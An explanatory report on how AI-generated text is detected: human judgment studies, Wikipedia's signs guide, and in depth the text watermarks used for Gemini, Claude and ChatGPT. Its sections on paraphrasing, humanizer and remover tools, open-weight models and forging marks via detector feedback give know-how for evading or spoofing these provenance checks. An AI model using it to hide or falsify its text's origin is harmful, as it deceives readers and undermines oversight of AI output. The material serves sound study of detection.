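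*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), a large study of news articles, reports that 1,054 participants could not distinguish AI text from human text in 2,318 judgments. The study adds less than its size suggests, because about 98% of the texts were AI-generated, leaving very few human ones for comparison. Its figures are also inconsistent, since the paper gives a minimum of five texts per participant, which would make more than 5,000 judgments.

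Suspicious readers can also do harm by mistaking human writing for AI writing. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans*, raters correctly identified only five of 30 human texts, calling 12 a mixture of human and AI writing and 13 AI-generated. *Confidence without consensus?* reports that confidence is a poor guide to who is right. Its reviewers judged urology abstracts written by Claude to be human nearly as often as human-written ones.

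Practice may help people recognize AI text if they find out when they are wrong. Earlier training raised accuracy only to about 55%, but participants in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) improved when they were told after each text whether a person or AI wrote it. Teachers seldom get that feedback because they may never find out who wrote a suspicious essay, so years of marking can make them more confident without making them more accurate.

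### Wikipedia's guide and its reuse

In *Signs of AI writing*, a guide based on thousands of AI-generated passages, the volunteer Wikipedia editors of WikiProject AI Cleanup have tried to write down what experienced readers notice. The signs include promotional words such as "breathtaking", vague attributions such as "experts believe", and leftover chatbot phrases such as "I hope this helps!" The guide is "not a ban on certain words, phrases, or punctuation", as quoted in FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025). People use the same patterns, because chatbots learned from human writing, including Wikipedia articles.

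Other signs concern facts and are harder to explain away. The A.V. Club's *Read this* mentions dead links, references to works that don't exist, and book numbers (ISBNs) with invalid checksums. The last digit of an ISBN is calculated from the others, so about nine in ten made-up numbers fail the check. Rewording the surrounding prose doesn't fix any of these errors.

In January 2026 the entrepreneur Siqi Chen released Humanizer, a free plugin designed to hide the signs of AI writing. It instructs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to avoid 24 patterns from the guide (Edwards, 2026). Within days, more than 1,600 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had bookmarked it. In June Jie Ding, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Minnesota, released a version of an earlier humanizer adapted for research papers and grant proposals (Shimabukuro, 2026, citing a report in Nature).

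Hiding a sign of AI writing can introduce a worse problem, such as an invented source. Briefly's *This plugin uses Wikipedia's AI-spotting guide* describes a sample rewrite from Chen's plugin that replaces "Experts believe" with "according to a 2019 survey by" a named source. The new wording sounds more human, but if the draft never mentioned a survey, the model has to find one or make one up. An editor who looks for an invented survey and can't find it has much stronger evidence of AI writing than a vague phrase would give.

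In their final round, Russell and colleagues also turned a list of signs into instructions, and the resulting articles completely fooled one reader in five. GPT-4o, given the same list and asked to identify AI text, caught only one of the 30 articles. Anyone who relies on such a list will miss many writers who have used it to disguise their text, and may accuse people who simply like the listed words. When the freelancers mistook human articles for AI, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because a journalist had used a word such as "delve" or "crucial".

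## How do text watermarks work, and which chatbots use them?

A text watermark is a keyed pattern in a chatbot's word choices, and it doesn't depend on how machine-like a passage sounds. Google has marked text from its Gemini chatbot this way since 2024. Anthropic announced a watermark for Claude in August 2026, and OpenAI followed with one for ChatGPT in October.

### Replacing chance with a key

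A chatbot normally uses a random number to choose the next token, with more probable tokens chosen more often. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey" but is unlikely to continue with "sugary". Either "overcast" or "grey" would usually work, so the choice between them can be left to chance.

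A watermarking program replaces the random number with one that it calculates from the key and the last few tokens. This number is called pseudorandom because it looks random to anyone without the key, but repeating the calculation always gives the same result. Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players use successive digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves still look random, but someone who knows pi could check a record of the game against its digits.

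Because the calculation includes the preceding words, the same key can favor "overcast" after one phrase and "grey" after another, so neither word becomes suspiciously common. The preceding words are also in the text, so a watermark detector needs only the text and the key, not the prompt or a stored copy of the answer.

A single match with the key is weak evidence of a watermark, but each additional match strengthens the evidence. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* gives the example of a secret sequence of 12 coin flips, which an ordinary coin would match on average only once in 4,096 attempts.

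### The green list

The green-list method, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, is the easiest to check by hand. At each step, a program uses the key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes every green token more likely before the model picks one. *LLM Output Watermarking and AI Content Provenance*, a tutorial, recommends putting half the vocabulary on the green list (γ = 0.5) and adding 2 to the log-probability of each green token (δ = 2). This multiplies a green token's odds against any red one by e², or about 7.4.

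If the model has two equally likely options, one green token and one red, the boost raises the green token's chance from 50% to 88%. But if a red token has a 99.9% chance before the boost, the model will still pick it at least 99.3% of the time.

To test a passage, the detector recreates the two lists at each step and counts the green tokens. If G of the T tokens are green, the score is:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

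The score measures how many standard deviations the count is above what chance would produce. In 200 tokens of human writing with γ = 0.5, about 100 should be green. If 140 are green, z is 40/7.07, or 5.7. About one in 130 million unmarked texts would reach that count.

Detectors that judge style have to estimate their false positive rate from samples of human writing, but a watermark detector's rate can be calculated, so a plain or formulaic style shouldn't raise it. The calculation assumes that each token is a separate trial. If a text repeats a phrase, the detector would count the same chance match several times. *TextSeal2*, a 2026 paper from Meta by Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, avoids this by scoring each combination of a token and its preceding tokens only once.

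Boosting green-list words changes the model's probabilities, so a green word may replace a slightly better red one.

### Aaronson's method

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had proposed a way to avoid that cost in 2022. For each candidate token v, a program uses the key and the preceding tokens to calculate a number R between 0 and 1. If the model gives the token a probability of p, the program picks the token with the highest value of:

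R^(1/p)

Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4, and the key gives them R values of 0.5 and 0.8. Their results are 0.31 and 0.57, so the program picks "grey". If "sugary" had a probability of 0.0001, even an R of 0.99 would give it a result near zero. Averaged over all possible keys, the program still picks "overcast" exactly 60% of the time. Researchers call methods with this property distortion-free.

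The detector recalculates R for every token in a passage and gives each one a score of −ln(1 − R). The "grey" above would score 1.6. Tokens in unmarked text score 1 on average, so 200 of them should total 200, give or take 14. In marked text, the chosen tokens tend to have high R values, which push up the total.

The drawback is that the key and the preceding tokens completely determine each choice. Identical prompts therefore tend to produce identical answers, as Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee note in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026).

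### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in *Nature* in 2024. It picks each token with a knockout tournament. It first draws candidates at random according to the model's probabilities, so a likely token can enter several times. In a tournament with eight places, "overcast" might take five and "grey" three.

The program uses the key and the preceding tokens to give each candidate token a first-round score, which in the simplest version is 0 or 1. It then pairs the candidates and advances the one with the higher score in each pair, breaking ties at random. The second and third rounds work the same way with new scores from the key, and the winner of the last round becomes the next token. A detector recalculates the scores and checks whether the tokens in a passage score higher than they would by chance.

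A word the model would almost never use will rarely enter the tournament, so it can't win just because the key favors it. If one word takes all eight places, the key has no effect on which word is chosen.

Anthropic uses a version of this method for Claude. Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work* notes that Anthropic hasn't published its production settings, so outsiders can't reproduce its version exactly.

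### textGrain's entropy budget

OpenAI can set in advance how much of the model's freedom in choosing words the textGrain watermark uses up. Xiang Li, first author of the textGrain paper, gave a simplified example in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, an interview by 樊 (2026) for the newspaper *China Science Daily*. A model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, each word still has a 50% chance. Under any one key, the model still picks the word at random, so a repeated prompt can get a different answer.

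The key makes word choice less random, and entropy measures how much. If the key shifts a choice between two equally likely words to 70–30, entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.88 bits, a loss of about 12%. In Aaronson's method, the key removes all of the entropy. textGrain limits the share that the key can remove at each step. The program divides the vocabulary into blocks, uses the key to score them, and shifts probability towards the high-scoring blocks as far as the limit allows.

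A watermark that influences the text less generally leaves less for a detector to find. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that textGrain is harder to detect than Aaronson's method in long texts where few tokens still carry the mark. They attribute this to OpenAI's design of textGrain, since another method with the same entropy cost can remain detectable where textGrain does not. The difference may not matter much for unedited text. Sander and colleagues tested textGrain and SynthID-Text on 200-token answers from an open model, and each method's detector caught 89% of the watermarked answers at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

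Techniques for speeding up chatbots can also weaken a watermark. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens at once, and the large model checks them and replaces those that don't fit its own probabilities. The replacements may lose the watermark or carry it under a different key. In tests by Sander and colleagues with speculative decoding on, the detection rate fell to 50% for SynthID-Text and 67% for textGrain, compared with 89% for their own method, TextSeal2. In Mistral's tests, its own method, Keyrings, did better than all three. Each team chose how to set up its rivals' methods, so neither ranking is settled.

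### Why some text carries little signal

All of these methods work only when the model has a real choice of words. Anthropic gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", where the only right continuation is "Mathematica". *Entropy-Guided Watermarking for LLMs* (2025) gives the similar example of a request for Shakespeare's most famous saying, where any change to "To be, or not to be" would make the answer wrong. Computer code often has to be exact too, although the programmer's comments in it leave more freedom.

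This can sharply lower the green-list score. Suppose a 200-token piece of code offers a real choice at only 40 tokens. If 70% of those are green and the other 160 split evenly, the total is 108 green tokens and z is only 1.1. About one in seven unmarked texts would score at least as high. A detector can recover some of the signal by using another language model to estimate which tokens the context nearly forced and giving those tokens less weight. If it counted only the 40 free tokens, z would be 2.5.

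Short texts have a similar problem. If 70% of the tokens in a 50-token passage are green, z is 2.8, half the score of a 200-token passage with the same share. About one in 300 unmarked passages of that length would have at least as many green tokens.

### What a mark proves

A watermark is evidence that a model chose many of the words, but not that it supplied the ideas. If a student writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it into English, the translation carries a watermark because Claude chose every English word. If another student gets a thesis, an argument and an outline from Claude but writes all the sentences alone, the essay carries no watermark, even though that student did less of the thinking.

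A watermark also can't show how much of the work the model did. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. Li made the same point about textGrain and described a watermark as a clue for tracing a text's origin.

A missing mark proves even less. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists several reasons why Claude's text may have no detectable mark. For example, the text may be very short, someone may have paraphrased it, or it may have come from a model that Anthropic wasn't yet marking. The text could also have come from another company's chatbot, because Claude's key can't detect a mark that OpenAI made with a different key.

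A watermark cannot identify a particular user. Anthropic says its watermark and key contain no information about the person, organization or chat. OpenAI's detector shows only whether it found a watermark, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*.

### Which chatbots mark their text

OpenAI had a text watermark years before it used one. In August 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had debated the project for about two years and been ready to release it for about a year. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* reproduces a passage in which one insider said, "It's just a matter of pressing a button."

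Surveys help explain the delay. In April 2023, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one, but 69% of ChatGPT users expected such technology to cause false accusations. Nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. Willison (2024) argued that a watermark would put OpenAI at a disadvantage without stopping determined cheats, who could switch to an unmarked model. EU marking rules that took effect in August 2026 reduce that disadvantage, because OpenAI's main rivals must now mark their text in Europe too.

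The table compares the three largest known deployments.

| Company | Method | Text it marks | Who can check for the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini, since 2024 | Early testers from a waiting list (as of May 2025) |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Supported Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organizations, in a private preview |
| OpenAI | textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex for eligible EU users; API customers anywhere who switch it on | Approved researchers and expert organizations |

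Google's deployment is the oldest and probably the largest. Gemini has 1 billion users (Bergmann, 2026, *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know*). The Australian Computer Society reports that Google watermarks most of the text its AI generates. Google has also released SynthID-Text as open-source software, so other developers can watermark their models' text with their own keys.

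Anthropic watermarked its new models first and then added older ones. By early December 2026, its list of watermarked models had grown to 19, including Claude Opus 3 from 2024. The watermarks also appear when customers use these models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the temperature or similar settings, which control how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one.

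OpenAI announced its text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026 and planned to switch it on over the following weeks for eligible EU users of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. Customers who build products with OpenAI's API can turn the watermark on in any country, but only for some models, and it is off by default. Rijo notes that OpenAI didn't say which models or what makes a ChatGPT user's text eligible. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations".

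As a result, a student's essay in the United States carries a watermark if it comes from a current Claude model, but normally doesn't if it comes from ChatGPT. An American university that finds no watermark in an essay therefore learns very little about whether AI wrote it.

Anthropic says it marks text worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka questioned this because a company can switch a watermark on or off each time a model generates text. A reader replied that Anthropic can't know where a text will end up. OpenAI's rollout shows that a company can limit marking by the user's location, but text that someone in the US generates and sends to Europe will usually arrive unmarked.

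Many other companies have promised to mark their text. About 190 organizations, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral and Cohere, signed the EU's code of practice. Meta has also released the code for its TextSeal watermark, and Mistral published a method called Keyrings on 2 December 2026. Neither signing the code of practice nor publishing a method shows that a company's chatbot already marks its text.

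### Who can use the detectors

In August 2026 Anthropic promised a detection API "soon". By early December it was available only as a private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, news organizations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organizations and EU civil society groups can apply for access, as can some businesses that need to check their own Claude output to comply with EU law. A university could therefore apply, but a student it accused would have no independent way to repeat the test.

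OpenAI decides on applications case by case. It kept its detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". Restricting access also makes it harder for humanizer developers to test their rewrites against the detector.

Each company holds its own key, so a teacher who wanted to rule out Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT would need access to three detectors. If each detector had a false positive rate of 1%, using all three would raise a human-written essay's chance of being wrongly flagged to nearly 3%.

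TextSeal2 combines two keys, and its developer can publish one and keep the other secret. Anyone could then use the public key to run a weaker test that looks for a faint version of the mark, while the developer could still run the full test with both keys.

### Users' objections

Anthropic's announcement provoked far more anger than Google's watermark had, although the techniques are nearly the same. Some users said they were canceling their subscriptions, and watermark removers spread quickly on GitHub. Bergmann, who writes for IBM, calls the fears misguided and points out that Google had been marking Gemini's text for two years with almost no controversy. IBM signed the same code of practice, so he isn't neutral, but he is right that readers can't see Claude's mark.

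The most practical complaint is that human writing could be marked as AI text when Claude has only edited it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warns that press officers who use Claude to tidy up their press releases could give the releases an AI signature. Revolgy's *Claude’s hidden AI watermark* relays a Forbes report about a radio host who switched from Grammarly to Claude for proofreading and then learned that his own writing would be marked.

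Anthropic replies that the watermark applies only to words Claude chooses, so a proofread text may contain too few of them for a detector to find the watermark. This fits how watermarks work, because when a model copies someone else's sentence, each next word is nearly certain and the key has almost no influence on it.

But the reply covers only light editing. Suppose a green-list watermark made 70% of Claude's tokens green, compared with half of the other tokens. If Claude corrected 30 tokens in a 1,000-token press release, z would be 0.4, far too low to notice. If Claude reworded half the release, z would be 6.3, and the detector would find a strong mark even though all the facts and the argument came from the press officer. A user who asks Claude to "improve" a draft may not know in advance how much it will reword. Anthropic's help page warns that proofread text can carry a mark.

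Writers have also objected to the idea that words are interchangeable. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* argues that the difference between "grey" and "overcast" can matter to an author, and cites the journalism academic Jeff Jarvis, who accuses Anthropic of devaluing writing. Anthropic answers that its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability. It also cites Google's test on about 20 million Gemini responses, where thumbs-up rates for watermarked and unwatermarked text differed by 0.01%.

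404 Media is right that a thumbs-up is a crude measure of prose. Google also had people compare watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side, and they saw no difference in quality, but that doesn't rule out subtle effects a careful writer might notice. Removing the watermark wouldn't make word choice more deliberate, though, because an unwatermarked chatbot also uses a random number to choose between "grey" and "overcast". The 404 Media writer concedes that the real problem may be AI-generated text altogether.

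The chief executive of Writer, an AI company, claimed that the watermark in effect treats everything Claude generates as Anthropic's property. Anthropic says that a watermark doesn't change who owns a text or what rights the user has under Anthropic's terms.

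## Does a watermark survive editing, paraphrasing and removal tools?

A text watermark usually survives a few corrections, but it weakens quickly when someone changes words throughout the text, and a thorough paraphrase can remove most of it. For Claude, Anthropic says only that light editing probably leaves some of the watermark and that replacing every word removes it. The company adds that a text rewritten so completely is arguably no longer AI-generated, which is reasonable if a person did the rewriting but less so if a second chatbot did.

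### How fast the signal fades

In the earlier green-list example, 140 of 200 tokens were green and the score, z, was 5.7. Suppose whether a token is green depends on that token and the four before it. If an editor replaces one token, the context for the next four also changes, so all five are now green only by chance.

A token still counts as evidence of the watermark only if the editor hasn't changed it or any of the four tokens before it. If the editor replaces 10% of the tokens at random, 59% (0.9⁵) still count, and the average z-score falls to about 3.3. If the editor replaces 25%, only 24% (0.75⁵) still count, and the average falls to about 1.3, well below the 2.33 needed for a false positive rate of 1%. Scores vary around these averages, so the detector would still detect the watermark in about five in six passages after the lighter edit and one in six after the heavier one.

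This illustration shows why a watermark that uses more context is more fragile. It does not model any company's product. The table gives the average z for the same passage when the green list depends on different numbers of preceding tokens.

| Preceding tokens used | Unedited | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one fixed list) | 5.7 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| One | 5.7 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Four | 5.7 | 3.3 | 1.3 |

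A fixed word list survives editing best, but it favors the same words in every text. Anyone who collects enough of the chatbot's output could work out much of the list by counting words, then avoid those words or use them to forge the watermark. Basing the list on more of the preceding words hides the pattern better but makes the watermark easier to damage.

The location of the edits matters too. If the editor rewrites one block of 50 tokens and leaves the other 150 alone, z is still about 4.1, even though the same share of the text has changed. The watermark is also easier to detect in longer passages. A passage with a quarter of its tokens replaced at random would need to be about 600 tokens long, instead of 200, for its average score to reach the threshold.

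### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI tested its textGrain watermark at a target false positive rate of 1%. The detector found the mark in about 80% of unedited psychology passages with 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and 95% of those with 400 tokens (roughly 300 words). Rijo reports that the rates for mathematics were "substantially lower", because mathematical text offers fewer choices of wording.

樊 reports a separate editing test on 400-token texts, which are about 300 words long. The detector caught 92% of them before editing, 66% after someone replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, and 17% after someone replaced 25%, or about 75 words. The synonym attack that Shill and Nandi used on ordinary detectors changed about a fifth of the words, and most paraphrasers change more.

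At a detection rate of 17%, a positive result is still useful, but a negative result is very weak evidence that a human wrote the text. Suppose a university checks 100 human texts and 100 watermarked ChatGPT texts in which students have replaced a quarter of the words. The detector would flag 17 of the ChatGPT texts and one human text, so nearly all its flags would be right. But 83 of the 182 texts it passed would be from ChatGPT.

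OpenAI said in August 2024 that an earlier watermark withstood small changes well but not translation or rewriting by another model, which made it "trivial" to get around, according to The Decoder (2024). The textGrain figures suggest that replacing scattered words with synonyms can be enough to defeat a watermark, though the two watermarks differ and OpenAI may not have tested them in the same way.

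### Why do two studies of SynthID-Text disagree?

Google and Anthropic both use forms of SynthID-Text, so its resistance to rewriting matters more than that of most watermarks. *Vaporizer* (Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) reports that its most successful paraphraser removed the mark from 14% of texts, while *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) reports 98.3%. These figures measure different things, and neither is a good estimate of how often a paraphrase would remove the mark from a Gemini or Claude essay.

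Ng and colleagues generated watermarked text from 100 prompts and edited it in nine ways. SynthID-Text's detector gave the watermarked texts an average score of 0.563 and unwatermarked ones 0.501. The team counted a watermark as removed only if the score fell below 0.5, but about half of unwatermarked texts score above that. A tool that erased every trace of the watermark would therefore be counted as successful only about half the time.

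A fairer test would set the threshold so that the detector flags 1% of unmarked texts. Based on the averages and spreads that Ng and colleagues report, that threshold would be about 0.522. The last column below estimates how many texts the detector would then miss, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. BART and Pegasus are older language models that the team used to paraphrase the texts.

| Edit | Average score | Counted as removed (below 0.5) | Estimated misses at a 1% false positive rate |
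|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | – | 1% |
| BART paraphrase | 0.544 | 3% | 15% |
| Pegasus paraphrase | 0.538 | 14% | 35% |
| Deleting words | 0.514 | 3% | 80% |
| Swapping words | 0.512 | 9% | 85% |
| Synonyms | 0.510 | 11% | 90% |

The ranking changes completely. Pegasus did best by the team's measure because its scores varied widely, so more of them fell below 0.5, but its average stayed well above that of unmarked text. The scores may have varied so much because Pegasus produced shorter texts, which have noisier scores.

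Replacing words with synonyms lowered the average score most, but it also raised grammatical errors from about 2 per text to 24. The team drew the synonyms from a lexical database, and a language model could probably choose replacements that fit better.

These results also allow a rough check of the decay calculation. The team replaced up to 30% of the words with synonyms. At 30%, the calculation predicts that a watermark using four preceding tokens would keep 17% of its signal and one using a fixed list would keep 70%. SynthID-Text kept about 15%, and Unigram, a fixed-list watermark, kept about 67%. The calculation is less accurate for deletion, where SynthID-Text lost nearly four-fifths of its signal after the team deleted at most 10% of the words.

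A third watermark in the study failed after every kind of edit. It hides a digital signature that anyone can verify without a secret key, but verification needs the exact original tokens. Public verification may appeal to a student who wants to challenge an accusation, but this watermark could rarely help once someone has edited the essay.

Tamim and Khan examined whether watermark results could serve as evidence in US courts. They generated 30 texts of only 50 tokens each with an open version of SynthID-Text, had a small language model paraphrase them repeatedly, and kept 236 paraphrases that stayed close to the originals in meaning. Their detector labels scores from 0.47 to 0.53 "uncertain", and it confidently recognized only six of the 30 originals before any paraphrasing.

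Of the 236 paraphrases, 59 came from those six texts. The detector no longer recognized the watermark in 58 of the 59, which gives the 98.3% figure. Those 58 are 24.6% of all the paraphrases. About 56 of them changed from "watermarked" to "uncertain", so the detector rarely concluded that the watermark was absent.

The choice of texts also inflates the figure. When a detector recognizes only a fifth of watermarked texts, those it recognizes tend to be the ones that scored high by luck, so any rewrite is likely to lower their scores even if it does little to the watermark. The detector was also unreliable on human writing, flagging 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts as watermarked. It even flagged a standard typing-test sentence.

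WaterPark, a larger 2025 study that Tamim and Khan cite, is a better guide. It tested 10 watermarks against 12 kinds of attack and found that SynthID-Text's detection rate fell from 99.8% to 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing. A single rewrite by ChatGPT cut every watermark's detection rate to below 30%. Results also depended heavily on which model wrote the text. Under the same attack, the green-list method's detection rate was 86% on one model and 33% on another.

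Watermarks are much more dependable when nobody has tried to disguise the text. Mistral reports detection rates of 91% to 95% for its Keyrings watermark at a false positive rate of 0.1%. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) detected 99.4% of unedited 200-token texts at a nominal false positive rate of one in 100,000, and wrongly flagged six of a million unmarked texts. But paraphrasing substantially weakened every watermark the paper tested, so it proposes its system for organizations that check documents they already have, such as a company that wants to know whether staff used AI in its internal reports. The company could run the check without showing the reports to the AI provider.

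### The removal tools of August 2026

Watermark removers appeared within days of Anthropic's announcement. The most popular was Watermarks Remover, an open-source project by the entrepreneur Guillaume Meyer, who said the first version took about five hours to build. It had more than 4,500 stars, or bookmarks, on GitHub on 13 August, according to SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026). Six days later it had more than 14,000, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic’s AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it* (2026). American searches for "AI watermark remover" had risen 60% in a week.

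Many of these tools didn't touch the watermark. SC Media reported that they often focused on deleting hidden characters or file metadata, which is much easier than changing a pattern in the word choices. Anthropic says its watermark adds nothing to the text and uses no hidden characters, so deleting such characters leaves the watermarked words in place. Deleting metadata doesn't remove the watermark either, because Anthropic keeps its signed file records separate from it.

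The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) treats watermarking, structural marking, metadata, logging and detection as five separate methods. A tool that defeats one of them may leave the others intact.

A tool has to rewrite the text to weaken the watermark itself. SC Media reported on 13 August that Meyer had admitted the rewriting part of his tool didn't work yet. By 19 August, Stanciuc was describing a tool that stripped hidden characters and metadata and then rewrote the text, without any guarantee that the watermark was gone.

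Nobody outside Anthropic could check whether the removers worked, because the company hadn't released a detector. There may also have been no watermarked text to test. Stanciuc writes that Anthropic had been marking Claude's output since 2 August, but Anthropic wrote in a 14 August post that "future Claude models" would carry the watermark and that it was still working on adding it to older ones. If the post is right, the first removers came out before the watermark did, so seeing no sign of a watermark after using them was not evidence that they had removed one.

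Judging by the research on paraphrasing, a remover that rewrites heavily probably weakens Claude's watermark too. The remover's developer could test it on the open version of SynthID-Text, but the result might not apply to Claude because Anthropic hasn't published its settings. Customers of an ordinary humanizer can check the output with a public AI detector, while those who buy a watermark remover mostly have to trust the seller. Removers can also change facts and quotations, as any rewriting tool can. SC Media also warns of a supply chain risk, since demand is high and users can't easily verify what the tools do.

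Meyer says he supports "content attribution" but objects to watermarking because it "treats authorship as a binary thing". His tool doesn't solve that problem, because it removes evidence of AI involvement without providing a more precise account of who did what.

### Could a better watermark resist rewriting?

Developers can make watermarks more robust by using error-correcting codes, which recover a message even when part of it is damaged. A watermark built this way can survive changes to a fixed share of the tokens, but there is a theoretical limit on what any watermark can withstand.

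Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark "strong" if no attacker with realistic computing power can erase it without making the text significantly worse. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

- The attacker can judge whether a changed text is still a good answer to the original prompt.
- The attacker can make small random changes that often keep the quality, and a manageable number of such changes can lead from one good answer to almost any other.

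The attacker in the proof doesn't need to know the key or which watermark the company uses. Starting with a watermarked essay on the causes of the First World War, the attacker makes a small change, keeps it if the essay is still as good, and repeats this many times. Eventually the essay is close to a random choice from all the good essays on the subject, whatever the original wording was. A detector with a low false positive rate can flag only a small share of those essays, because most of them are unrelated to the key.

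The same total variation distance that limits ordinary detectors makes this precise. If the detector's false positive rate on good answers is α, and the distance between the attacker's final text and a truly random good answer is ε, then:

detection rate ≤ α + ε

With α at 1% and ε at 2%, the detector would catch at most 3% of the attacker's texts. A better detector wouldn't help, because the final text would hardly depend on the key.

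The second assumption is easier to dispute. There are countless good essays on the First World War, and a series of small changes could plausibly connect most of them. But almost any small change might spoil a poem with a strict rhyme scheme. This exception gives watermark developers little help, because text with so few acceptable wordings also leaves the model little room to embed a watermark.

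Another weakness is that the final essay only has to be a good answer to the prompt, so it could make a different argument from the original. A student who needs a passable essay might not care, but a lobbyist with a particular message would have to reject every change that altered it. That leaves fewer acceptable texts and could leave no way to get from one to another. The attacker must also judge quality accurately enough that small errors don't build up over many changes.

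The theorem doesn't cover how much effort removal takes in practice, so it is compatible with a watermark that survives casual editing. Luan and colleagues, who treat robustness as something to measure by experiment, point out that researchers have no agreed formal definition of a change that preserves meaning. The paraphrasing experiments are therefore better evidence about today's watermarks, while the theorem is a reason to doubt that future watermarks will stop a determined attacker.

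### Models that anyone can run

Some AI text never has a watermark to remove. A language model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and some developers publish them for anyone to download. SynthID-Text, textGrain and the other methods used by the large chatbot companies work in the software that picks each token and don't change the weights, so someone who runs a downloaded model can use software that doesn't add a watermark.

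Google's open version of SynthID-Text therefore depends on cooperation, since any developer can leave it out.

If a student has an open-weight model paraphrase a watermarked essay from Claude, the new words carry no watermark. If the student uses ChatGPT in the EU instead, the paraphrase may lose most of Claude's watermark and gain OpenAI's. A university with access only to Anthropic's detector would then find nothing, even though both chatbots had watermarked their output.

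Researchers are trying to put the watermark into the model's weights. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) does this for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and send each token through only a few of them. The researchers train a few secretly chosen experts to favor words on a secret green list. To check a text, the developer runs it through its own copy of the model to see where those experts would have been active, then tests whether the words that follow are on the green list more often than expected.

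In tests on eight models, the method detected 92.5% of texts on average at a false positive rate of 1%. The models lost only 0.4% of their accuracy on standard benchmarks, but their perplexity rose by 14%, which suggests their predictions became somewhat worse.

Someone who has the model's weights can weaken the mark by training the model further. After 1,000 more steps, the detection rate fell to between 60% and 66%. The mark also partly survived when te Lintelo and colleagues trained a different model to imitate the marked one, with a detection rate of 79% to 81%.

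The team designed the method for stolen models and assumed that the thief has no unmarked copy. A company that publishes its weights could meet that condition by releasing only the marked version. But users could choose another company's model, and nobody can recall the unmarked models already downloaded. Marked weights would therefore make it easier to trace text from a particular open model, but not from open-weight models in general.

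### Forged watermarks

Spoofing, the reverse of removal, is forging a watermark so that a detector wrongly attributes a text to a particular model. A forger might want to make a rival's own essay look AI-generated, or make it seem that a company's chatbot wrote something dangerous.

The simplest forgery method relies on the watermark surviving small edits. In the 200-token example, changing one token affects the evidence from at most five tokens, so z falls only from 5.7 to about 5.5. If that token is "not", the edit could reverse the meaning of what the chatbot wrote and still leave a strong watermark. A sturdier watermark makes this forgery easier, because more of the text can change before the watermark disappears.

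A forger can also create the watermark without the key if a detector gives enough feedback. Luan and colleagues used exact feedback from detectors to assemble texts that tested positive, and succeeded against all three green-list detectors they tried. This is a good reason for Anthropic and OpenAI to restrict access to their detectors.

The usual false positive rate gives no protection against forgery, because it measures accidental matches and a forger deliberately chooses words that pass the test. Luan and colleagues' rate of about one in 100,000 applies only to text written without reference to the key or the detector. Their system can prove that the provider ran the test honestly with the right key, but not that the provider's model wrote the text.

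A watermark can appear in text the marked model didn't write even if nobody forged it, because a model trained on another model's watermarked output can learn part of the pattern and reproduce it. Tamim and Khan therefore list three possible explanations for a genuine detection: the marked model wrote the text, a model trained on its output did, or someone forged the mark. A court or university would need other evidence, such as drafts or chat records, to tell which is true.

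## How do detection and evasion differ across languages?

AI detectors can work well in languages other than English if their developers train and calibrate them for those languages. Otherwise, a detector that is useful in English may do no better than guessing in Chinese.

### Why English detectors fail elsewhere

A trained classifier learns the patterns of AI prose from examples, and many of these patterns are specific to one language. Chatbots' overuse of "delve", for example, doesn't help identify AI text in Arabic. Statistical detectors don't need examples of AI text, but they rely on a language model's tokens, which represent some languages better than others.

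Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, usually get their vocabulary from data with far more English than Greek or Tamil. A common English word is therefore one token, while a Greek word may be several fragments. After the first fragment or two, the remaining ones are often easy to predict whether a person or a model wrote the word, so they provide little evidence of authorship.

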